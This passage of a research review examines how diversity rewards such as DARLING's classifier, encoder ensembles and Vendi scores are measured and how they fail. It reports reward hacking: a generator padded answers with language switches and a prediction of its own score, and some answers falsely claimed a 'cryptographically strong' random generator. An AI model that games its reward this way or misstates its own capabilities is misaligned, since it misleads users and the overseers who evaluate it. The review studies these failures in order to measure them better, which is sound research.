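The 14-billion-parameter model solved 70.2% of problems within 128 attempts when trained with DARLING, compared with 60.0% when trained for quality alone. The four published first-attempt results average 36.1% with DARLING and 32.2% without it, although the paper's summary gives this gain as 1.9 points.

The generator learned to game the word-sequence reward on these problems. It sometimes switched languages or commented on the problem's difficulty. One response gave its final answer, 8, then added sections on what it had learned, similar problems and a prediction of its own score. The checker ignored this text, but the new word sequences raised the diversity score. Chen and colleagues saw the same kind of padding with a sentence encoder.

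### Shared labels in training and testing

DARLING's count of distinct answers is not an independent test. NoveltyBench's classifier could take only 512 tokens, so Li and colleagues trained a new one for longer texts on the same 1,000 labelled pairs. It was 78% accurate on the 100 test pairs. They trained the generator with this new classifier, but the count on NoveltyBench came from the original one. If the labels wrongly count a trivial change as a real difference, both classifiers can learn the mistake, and training a generator with one will raise the count from the other.

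The mathematics results are less vulnerable to labeling errors. The mathematics classifier learned from labels that a language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, produced, so its 89% accuracy on 200 held-out pairs measures agreement with that model, not with people. But the final test counts correct answers without using the classifier, so labeling errors could make training less effective without causing wrong answers to be counted as right.

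*Creative Priming* independently tested DARLING on open-ended prompts. It trained Qwen3-8B with DARLING and with a reward that multiplies quality by embedding distance, then sampled 64 responses to each of 100 prompts.

| Training | Quality (out of 100) | Distinct answers | Mean embedding distance × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 90.5 | 18.1 | 12.3 |
| DARLING | 93.6 | 20.5 | 11.7 |
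| Quality × embedding distance | 87.5 | 37.1 | 26.0 |

DARLING again improved quality and roughly preserved the original model's diversity. The embedding reward doubled the number of distinct answers, even though the NoveltyBench classifier, not an encoder, did the counting. The experiment did not include quality-only training, so it doesn't show how much diversity the model would have lost without DARLING's classifier.

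Other studies now depend on the same labels. For example, *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) uses the NoveltyBench classifier to count unique outputs from 276 pairs of language models. A mistake in the original annotations could therefore affect several apparently separate findings.

### Agreement between diversity measures and people

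Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct recent test of these measures in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*. They recruited 22 people to label 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses as the same or different. Eleven used their own sense of a meaningful difference, while the other eleven received a definition for each type of task, such as a different plot or genre for creative writing. The two groups' majority votes correlated at 0.90.

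The table shows each measure's rank correlation with the majority vote of the group without task definitions. The language-model judges did receive the definitions.

| Measure | All pairs | Questions with several correct answers | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Embedding distance | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| NoveltyBench classifier | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Three language-model judges | 0.90 to 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 to 0.87 |

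A general embedding model agreed with people more closely than the classifier trained on human labels did. Its disadvantage against the language-model judges is smaller than it looks. The judges gave yes-or-no answers, so their rank correlation with the human labels could reach 1. Because the labels take only two values, even a distance that ranks every different pair above every identical one has a rank correlation of only about 0.87 if half the pairs are labelled different.

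Each task's result is based on only 15 pairs, so the classifier's 0.13 is a rough estimate. Such classifiers may also be limited by a lack of context. DARLING's version receives the two responses but not the prompt, so it can't account for which differences matter for that prompt. The language-model judges were given both the prompt and a definition suited to the task.

Li and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about language-model judges, finding that GPT-4o and o1-mini matched the NoveltyBench labels less well than the trained classifiers did. But the judges were asked only whether the second response added substantial new information, whatever the task. The two studies also defined a correct answer differently, since Jain and colleagues compared their judges with the majority judgment of eleven people.

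People's ratings of diversity can depend on quality. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) cites Tevet and Berant's (2021) finding that people often confuse the two, and therefore collected its large set of diversity ratings from a language model. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues cite the same work as finding that automatic measures often correlate poorly with human judgments of content diversity.

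*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) found signs of this effect. Three people rated each set of five stories for quality and diversity from 1 to 5. The method with the best quality ratings, DIVLM, beat another method by 31% on people's diversity ratings but by only 10.5% on an automatic measure. The paper suggests that raters may give less credit for variety when the stories are poor. Its learned diversity reward matched people's ranking of the methods better than cosine distance did, but the comparison covered only three methods.

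Simple measures sometimes agree well with human judgments. *Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation* (2025) reports strong correlations between human diversity ratings and several automatic scores, including word overlap and cosine similarity. The agreement may depend on how varied the test material is. Almost any measure can separate near-copies from unrelated stories, but it is harder to tell whether two competent stories differ in a way readers care about.

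### Disagreement between annotators

In the study by Jain and colleagues, annotators agreed on 90% of labels overall. They agreed on 99% for questions with one correct answer but only 74% for creative writing, where two people guessing at random would agree half the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.67 overall. Human labels are therefore least consistent for creative writing, where a diversity bonus is most likely to be useful.

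People also only partly agree when they rate originality. In *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026), two people rated 147 answers to a test of creative thinking. They gave the same score 48% of the time and were within one point of each other 99% of the time. Their agreement was 0.63 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and a language model's agreement with their average score was 0.47. These ratings concern single answers, so they are only indirect evidence of how people judge differences between answers.

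Some disagreement is random error. When Ding and colleagues reversed 5% of the judgments in the robot-arm task, the search score barely changed, but reversing 20% lowered it from 72.5 to 62.6. People may also disagree because they consistently pay attention to different things, and this kind of disagreement doesn't average out with more labels.

Suppose one group of readers judges similarity by genre and another, equally large, judges it by whether the ending is happy. If they are asked whether a ghost story with a happy ending is more like a sad ghost story or a happy comedy, their votes cancel out. Other comparisons still preserve both features. If the same story is compared with a sad ghost story and a sad comedy, the first group picks the ghost story and the second has no preference, so the ghost story gets about 75% of the votes. Opposing views about what makes stories similar are therefore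 less damaging than opposing tastes, which can completely remove the effect of genre from preference data. The pooled distance still won't match either group's judgments exactly, and Wang and colleagues leave differences between people to future work.

Using one annotator avoids visible disagreement but makes that person's view the standard. Using the same annotators for quality and difference lets one mistake affect both judgments. If they overlook an invented quotation, for example, they may rate the response too highly and also call it equivalent to an honest one. Hiring two separate groups would reduce errors particular to individuals, but not errors that most people make. Jain and colleagues asked for "same" or "different" instead of an overall preference to separate diversity from quality. This makes the question clearer, though the quality of the responses can still influence the answers.

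### Optimising a learned judgment

A classifier that is accurate on ordinary responses may become less accurate once a generator trains against it, because training reinforces any response that is rewarded, even by mistake. Using a yes-or-no answer limits this problem somewhat. Once the classifier labels a response different from all seven others, moving further away adds no reward, whereas an embedding distance can keep rewarding a generator for drifting off topic. But a trivial change that flips the classifier's answer gets the same reward as a completely new idea.

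Some of DARLING's published examples may show this. In one, the user asked for a single shop to try for a leather wallet and said they didn't need an explanation. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. The DARLING version suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a long explanation. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because the reasons differ. Someone who wanted only the name of a shop would probably disagree.

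In another example, the prompt asks for a number between 1 and 100. The original model chose 53 four times, while the DARLING version chose 53, 73, 67 and 53. Three of the DARLING version's four answers said the number came from a "cryptographically strong" random number generator, which the model did not have. The numbers varied more, but there were also more ways for the surrounding text to make repeated numbers look different.

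*Creative Priming* also found that its DARLING model wrote long answers with heavy formatting. The classifier may not be the cause, since reward models can favour length and formatting too. A few examples can't show how much of the measured diversity comes from the added length and formatting.

Collecting new judgments during training could correct the classifier as the generator changes, much as Ding and colleagues did in their robot tasks. DARLING instead uses a fixed set of labels collected before training. A simple check would be to have people label pairs of responses from the trained generator and compare the classifier's accuracy on those pairs with its original 78%. If accuracy had fallen mainly because the classifier called equivalent responses different, the generator would have learned to exploit the classifier's errors.

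## Using several encoders and holding one out

Fresh human labels can reveal a diversity measure's errors, but collecting them throughout training is expensive. A cheaper safeguard is to combine several encoders in the diversity bonus, or to hold one out and use it to check the results. Both approaches depend on the encoders making different mistakes.

### Rules for combining encoders

Suppose two encoders are each used to test whether two answers differ, with a yes-or-no result. A developer can count a difference if either encoder detects it, or only if both do. The lenient rule misses fewer real differences, because one encoder can detect what the other misses, but it also counts the spurious differences from both. The strict rule counts fewer spurious differences but misses more real ones.

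Suppose each of two encoders misses 20% of real differences and wrongly separates 20% of equivalent pairs. How much the second encoder helps depends on how correlated their errors are.

| Rule | Missed (independent errors) | Spurious (independent errors) | Missed (correlation 0.5) | Spurious (correlation 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One encoder | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Either encoder | 4% | 36% | 12% | 28% |
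| Both encoders | 36% | 4% | 28% | 12% |

These figures follow from a formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use to study mistakes that two models share. If the encoders have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If each encoder has an error rate of 0.2 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss a difference at a rate of $0.04+0.08=0.12$, three times the rate if their errors were independent. At a correlation of 1, the rate is 0.2, the same as with one encoder.

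A majority vote among three encoders can reduce both kinds of error at once. If each encoder is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. If instead each pair has an error correlation of 0.5 and all three are wrong together in 9% of cases, the majority is wrong 18% of the time, hardly better than one encoder.

Training affects which rule is better, because a generator becomes more likely to repeat any change that earns a reward. Under the lenient rule, each additional encoder brings new spurious differences for the generator to exploit. Under the strict rule, a trivial change earns a reward only if every encoder registers it as a difference. The strict rule is therefore safer in a training reward, but a change of genre earns nothing if even one encoder is insensitive to genre.

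### Averages and products of similarity kernels

Most diversity scores use graded similarities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. A function that assigns a similarity to every pair of outputs is called a kernel, and the similarity matrix $K$ holds its values for one set. With $K^{(1)}$ and $K^{(2)}$ for two encoders' matrices, the three rules become

$$K^{\text{either}}_{ij}=K^{(1)}_{ij}K^{(2)}_{ij},\qquad K^{\text{avg}}_{ij}=\tfrac12\big(K^{(1)}_{ij}+K^{(2)}_{ij}\big),\qquad K^{\text{both}}_{ij}=\max\big(K^{(1)}_{ij},K^{(2)}_{ij}\big)$$

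The product of the two similarities is high only if both are high, so a difference that either encoder detects counts in full. With the average, a difference that only one encoder detects counts half. The average equals the similarity computed after joining the two embeddings end to end and rescaling the result to length 1. With the maximum, a difference counts only if both encoders detect it.

Friedman and Dieng illustrate averaging with coloured shapes. Suppose a set contains a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square, and one encoder detects only shape while the other detects only colour.

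| Similarity | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.67 | 2 |
| Colour only | 0.67 | 2 |
| Product | 1 | 4 |
| Average | 0.67 | 2.83 |
| Maximum | 0.33 | Undefined |

Averaging leaves the mean distance unchanged but raises the Vendi score, because shape and colour vary independently in this set. Friedman and Dieng present this as an advantage of the Vendi score. They also averaged four measures of word overlap to compare image captions.

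The maximum fails because the red circle matches the red square, and the red square matches the blue square, but the red circle and the blue square do not match at all. No set of vectors can have these similarities. The matrix has eigenvalues of 3, 1, 1 and −1, and the Vendi score requires that no eigenvalue be negative. A developer who wants the strict rule can use mean pairwise distance or distance to the nearest neighbour, which don't have this requirement.

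Multiplying similarities across encoders has its own problems. Two cosines of −0.5 multiply to 0.25, so a pair that both encoders place far apart would look fairly similar. Small differences also accumulate, so if ten encoders each give a pair a similarity of 0.9, the product is only 0.35.

Any combination also depends on scale. If one encoder's cosines range from 0.8 to 1 and another's from 0.2 to 1, the second largely determines the average. A Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$ for a distance $d$, has a similar problem because someone has to choose the bandwidth $\sigma$. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (Ospanov and Farnia, 2024) uses a bandwidth of 30 with DINOv2, 5 with CLIP and 1 with SwAV, an encoder trained on unlabelled images. A single bandwidth for all three would have made some of them far more sensitive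 than others.

### Reward-model ensembles

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) provides early evidence on how much combining reward models helps. The team pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then trained five reward models from each copy on the same preference data, giving 25 for every task and size.

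All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, but they disagreed about outputs that one of them had selected. On dialogue and summarisation tasks, two models with different pretraining picked different best answers out of 16 more than half the time. Those with the same pretraining agreed more and tended to overrate the same outputs.

The researchers then combined reward models in groups of five and used them to choose among a generator's samples. In a test of summarising Reddit posts with the largest models, summaries chosen by groups whose members had different pretraining beat the original generator 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for groups with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. Sharing a pretrained base therefore removed more than half of the gain from using five models.

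Eisenstein and colleagues also compared ways of combining the scores, including the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. The choice made little difference, and the mean was usually among the best. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so they had to change the training loss before they could use the minimum or median. The change pulls the sum of the two rewards in each comparison towards zero. Distances have a natural zero and don't need this fix, but distances from different encoders still need a common scale.

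Even reward models with different pretraining shared some errors. About 8% of the responses in the dialogue data used a list format, but after the generator was trained against a group of these models, roughly half of its answers did. Rewarding quality doubled the length of summaries, while rewarding factual consistency made them shorter and less likely to include numbers. Every model in the group rewarded these changes, so combining their scores did not prevent them.

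Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushed the generator into regions far from the preference data, where all the reward models made the same wrong extrapolation. Several text encoders could fail similarly if, for example, they all placed a list far from a paragraph with the same content. That difference would be spurious even under the strict rule. However, the experiments measured errors in quality scores, so they do not show how often encoders make the same errors in measuring how different two texts are.

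*UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less compute because they put several scoring heads on one backbone. These would do little for a diversity measure, because no head can recover a difference that the backbone leaves out. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes the general point mathematically that adding reward models to an ensemble does not remove the mistakes they all share. If the models are unbiased, though, the loss in true reward from training on their combined score shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of models $n$ grows.

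### Shared errors across language models

Recent studies suggest that language models rarely make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both answered incorrectly. The two were more likely to choose the same wrong option if they came from the same developer or if both were more accurate. If encoders follow the same pattern, better encoders may make fewer errors but share more of those that remain.

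*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model when models share errors. When models answered a legal question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select that answer.

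Gorbett and colleagues' study is closer to the case of encoders, because it measures errors in internal features as well as in written answers. Fifteen open-weight models judged whether claims from five datasets were true. The researchers recorded each model's yes-or-no answer and trained a probe, a linear classifier that reads the final layer's features. Two models both accepted 13.3% of false claims in their answers, while two probes both accepted 9.1%. This comparison adjusts for how often the models and probes accept claims in general.

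The probes shared fewer errors than the answers only because they were more accurate. Their errors were slightly more correlated on average, at 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the answers. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation between probes from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, that rate was slightly higher across families than within them.

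The formula for shared errors shows why lowering the correlation may help so little. In the earlier example, two encoders with error rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.5 both fail on 12% of pairs. Halving the correlation reduces this to 8%, but halving the error rates reduces it to 5.5%. A more accurate second encoder may therefore help more than one whose errors are less correlated with the first's.

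Gorbett and colleagues also tested what researchers can learn about shared errors without labels. They gave the models pairs of contradictory claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false one, their answers are consistent and look correct. Agreement between encoders has the same limitation. If two encoders both place a ghost story next to a comedy, their distances don't show that they have missed a difference.

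It is also hard to choose models that will fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. They measured how far apart each pair of models was in MiniLM's embedding space, then counted how often the pair gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. After they adjusted for accuracy, the distance had almost no relation to shared errors (average correlation −0.02).

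A measure based on how well two models' answers compress together did somewhat better, with an average correlation of −0.15. Its advantage persisted when Tieman and Markou replaced MiniLM with two stronger encoders. They also used this measure to choose groups of five models, whose majority votes gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, a small improvement on the 12.7 for equally accurate groups. For encoders, measuring whether their errors coincide on pairs that people have labelled would be more direct.

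Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as models improve, they increasingly agree about which inputs are close together, even when one model processes images and another processes text. If they are right, independent encoders will become harder to find. However, the overlap between vision and language models in their tests was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paper leaves open how much of the remaining gap is noise. Models could also agree on broad topics but differ on finer questions, such as whether two stories about a lighthouse keeper have the same plot.

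### Finding where two encoders disagree

An overall correlation doesn't show which differences an encoder misses. *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia, 2025) proposes a method for finding groups of inputs that one encoder separates and another merges. The method subtracts one encoder's similarity matrix from the other's and examines the eigenvectors of the result.

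For example, suppose a set contains two ghost stories followed by two comedies. Encoder A gives a similarity of 1 to stories of the same genre and 0 to the rest, while encoder B gives every pair a similarity of 1. The difference between their matrices is

$$K^{A}-K^{B}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&-1&-1\\0&0&-1&-1\\-1&-1&0&0\\-1&-1&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Its only positive eigenvalue is 2, with eigenvector $(1,1,-1,-1)$. The signs of the eigenvector's entries separate the ghost stories from the comedies, so a person who reads the four stories can see that encoder B doesn't capture genre.

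A developer could use this to compare a reward model's features with those of a general encoder. But the method only finds disagreements between the two, so it cannot determine whether a difference between outputs matters to readers or find one that both encoders miss.

### Image metrics and the Inception network

Research on image generation has long used one representation to measure both quality and diversity. Inception is a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of its features for real images ($r$) and generated ones ($g$):

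$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Lower FID is better. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A generator with the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 gets an FID of 0.25, and so does one with the right standard deviation but a mean of 0.5. We therefore can't tell from the score alone whether the images have lost variety or shifted in what they look like.

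Precision and recall measure fidelity and diversity separately. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of the real images' range that the generated images cover. Researchers usually compute both from Inception features too, so a difference that those features don't capture can make both measurements inaccurate.

Friedman and Dieng computed Vendi scores from the same features, which shows how much the formula matters even with the same encoder. The table compares three generators of cat photographs.

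| Generator | Precision | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 0.63 | 0.52 | 13.1 |
| StyleGAN2 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 13.6 |
| RQ-VT | 0.53 | 0.48 | 14.9 |

ADM has the best recall but the lowest Vendi score. Friedman and Dieng suggest that ADM may cover much of the real images' range while producing many near-duplicates.

They also compared Inception features with raw pixels. For cat photographs, the main directions of variation corresponded to breeds in Inception's features and to brightness and colour in the pixels. Diversity within a category, measured with Inception's features, seemed lower for castles, which ImageNet treats as a category, and higher for clocks and keyboards, which are harder to classify. Training Inception to recognise a category may have removed some of the variation within it, as can happen with the feature collapse described earlier.

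Kynkäänniemi and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, showed that a score can easily improve when the images do not. They selected generated images so that Inception's predicted categories appeared in the same proportions as for real images. FID fell substantially, but the images looked no better. They also described a generator trained using another ImageNet-trained network. Its FID was comparable to StyleGAN2's, but people rated its images worse.

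The second example resembles the overlap between DARLING's classifier and its benchmark, which both learned from the same labels. Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar problem with reward models. An evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward models showed less reward hacking than a prompted language model not trained on those data. Using a different network is therefore not enough to make a check independent if that network learned from the same labels.

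*Exposing Flaws of Generative Model Evaluation Metrics and Their Unfair Treatment of Diffusion Models* (Stein et al., 2023) compared metrics with human ratings of realism and found that no existing metric correlated strongly with them. People found images from diffusion models more realistic than FID suggested, which the study attributes partly to the Inception features that FID uses. DINOv2 features matched people's judgments better.

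Ospanov and Farnia cite that result as their reason for measuring image diversity with DINOv2. But people in the experiment rated how realistic the images were, not how much they differed from each other, so an encoder that ranks generators well on realism might still miss some kinds of variety.

Recent studies have moved away from Inception but have not settled on one replacement. The methods described earlier use LPIPS, DreamSim, CLIP, DINOv2 or DINOv3. *GARDO* uses DINOv3 for both training and evaluation, which repeats the old problem with a newer network.

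### Vendi scores under different encoders

Ospanov and Farnia checked whether their versions of the Vendi score depend on the encoder. They varied the true diversity of image sets, for example by including more ImageNet categories, and computed the scores with DINOv2, CLIP and SwAV. The scores rose with diversity under all three. But these changes were large, and adding many more kinds of object to a sample should raise the scores with almost any image encoder.

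The number of samples can matter more than the encoder. The Vendi score for DALL-E 3 images rose from 240 with 2,000 images to 392 with 8,000. With cosine similarity and DINOv2 features, the score for ImageNet photographs nearly levelled off at about 5,000 images, but with a Gaussian kernel it was still rising at 20,000. Comparisons between generators therefore need equal numbers of samples.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, made a closer check on text. They study systems in which five copies of a language model write answers, read one another's work and revise. Their method, Creative-MAD, gives each copy a different way of thinking and shows it only the two answers furthest from its own, as measured by MiniLM. Because MiniLM influences the answers, its score is not an independent check, but the other four encoders in the table are held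 out.

| Encoder | Single model | Standard debate | Creative-MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 2.54 | 2.47 | 3.04 |
| Jina-v3 | 2.20 | 2.17 | 2.65 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 2.33 | 2.36 | 2.76 |
| BGE-base | 1.66 | 1.63 | 1.86 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 1.91 | 1.89 | 2.36 |

The scores are Vendi scores for five final answers to a prompt for scientific ideas, so they can range from 1 to 5. Creative-MAD scores highest under every encoder. After subtracting the minimum of 1 from each score, its gain over standard debate is 39% with MiniLM and between 30% and 54% with the other encoders, so there is no sign that MiniLM inflates the improvement.

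The paper's other main finding, that standard debate reduces diversity, is less secure on this benchmark. The larger difference appears with every encoder, but the direction of this smaller one depends on the encoder. Compared with a single model, debate's diversity is 1% to 3% lower with four encoders and about 1% higher with Qwen3-Embedding.

Nguyen and colleagues report that the other encoders' rankings of six methods correlated with MiniLM's at 0.93 on average. This correlation is high, but it comes from only one language model and one benchmark. The encoders are all general text encoders, as in DQO's encoder ablation, so they may agree partly because they share errors.

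People also rated Creative-MAD more diverse than standard debate in 35 of 40 comparisons, and its Vendi score was higher in 38. The ratings and the score agreed in 88% of comparisons, but they would agree in about 84% by chance because both ranked Creative-MAD higher so often. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the score can identify which sets are more diverse. The study provides better evidence that Creative-MAD is more diverse overall than that the score is right on any single prompt.

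Some of the added variety was also unwanted. When asked for a haiku, Creative-MAD once wrote an essay about haiku. An encoder can correctly place that essay far from the other answers, so adding more encoders would not solve this problem.

### A test of shared and separate features

The missing experiment would directly compare a diversity bonus from the reward model's own features with one from a separate encoder. A useful first step, before training anything, is to test the encoders on labelled pairs that separate differences in ideas from differences in quality and style.

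| Pair of answers to one prompt | Human judgment | Error that the pair can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A ghost story and a comedy, equally well written | Different ideas, equal quality | Missed difference |
| One story with and without an opening apology | Same idea, equal quality | Spurious difference from style |
| One story with two sets of character names | Same idea, equal quality | Spurious difference from minor details |
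| One story written well and badly | Same idea, unequal quality | Quality counted as diversity |

The ghost story and the comedy are the most important pair for a reward model, because its training does the least to make it represent them differently. People should judge whether the answers are equally good, since the reward model could be wrong to score them equally. Different people should judge whether the ideas differ, so that one person's mistake does not affect both labels.

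A simple measure of each encoder is how often it places two different ideas further apart than two versions of the same idea. Guessing would score 50%, and the encoders' distances don't need to be on a common scale. A developer can also choose a cut-off distance for each encoder using half of the pairs and count its errors on the other half. With about 250 pairs of different ideas, an error rate near 20% would have a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points.

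The same labels show how often two encoders fail on the same pairs, which helps in choosing the held-out encoder. It should be accurate and share few errors with the encoders used in training. An encoder trained on different data from theirs is more likely to share few errors with them, but it may still share many.

The second step is to train several versions of the same generator. One would receive only the quality reward. The others would also receive a diversity bonus, calculated from the reward model's last layer for one version and from a separate encoder for another. Further versions could use the reward model's features with the scoring direction projected out, or combine the reward model's features with the separate encoder's. Everything else should stay the same, including the reward model, the prompts and the bonus formula.

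Using the same bonus weight for every version would make the comparison unfair. If the reward model places most answers close together, its bonus varies less and has less influence on training. Each version should therefore be trained with several weights and random seeds, and the comparison should be between versions whose answers people rate as equally good. The held-out encoder should not be used to choose the weights or decide when to stop training, because that would favour versions that happen to exploit its errors.

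Researchers should then score the results with the held-out encoder and have people judge them, using the same number of answers per prompt for each version. These scores and judgments help explain a change in diversity relative to the generator trained only for quality.

| Training encoder | Held-out encoder | People | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More diverse | More diverse | More diverse | The gain is real |
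| More diverse | No change | No change | The generator exploits errors specific to the training encoder |
| More diverse | More diverse | No change | The encoders share a spurious difference |
| More diverse | No change | More diverse | The held-out encoder misses a real difference |

Human raters should compare whole sets of answers without knowing which version produced them, and rate quality and relevance separately. A set containing the essay about haiku could then score well on variety but badly on relevance. The raters should also label individual pairs from the trained generators, which would reveal whether training had exploited an encoder's errors.

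The human comparison needs more prompts than existing studies have used. If people favour one version's sets 60% of the time, it takes about 200 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference. Chen and colleagues used 18 prompts, and Nguyen and colleagues used 40. These were enough to detect large gains over a baseline, but the gap between shared and separate features could be much smaller.
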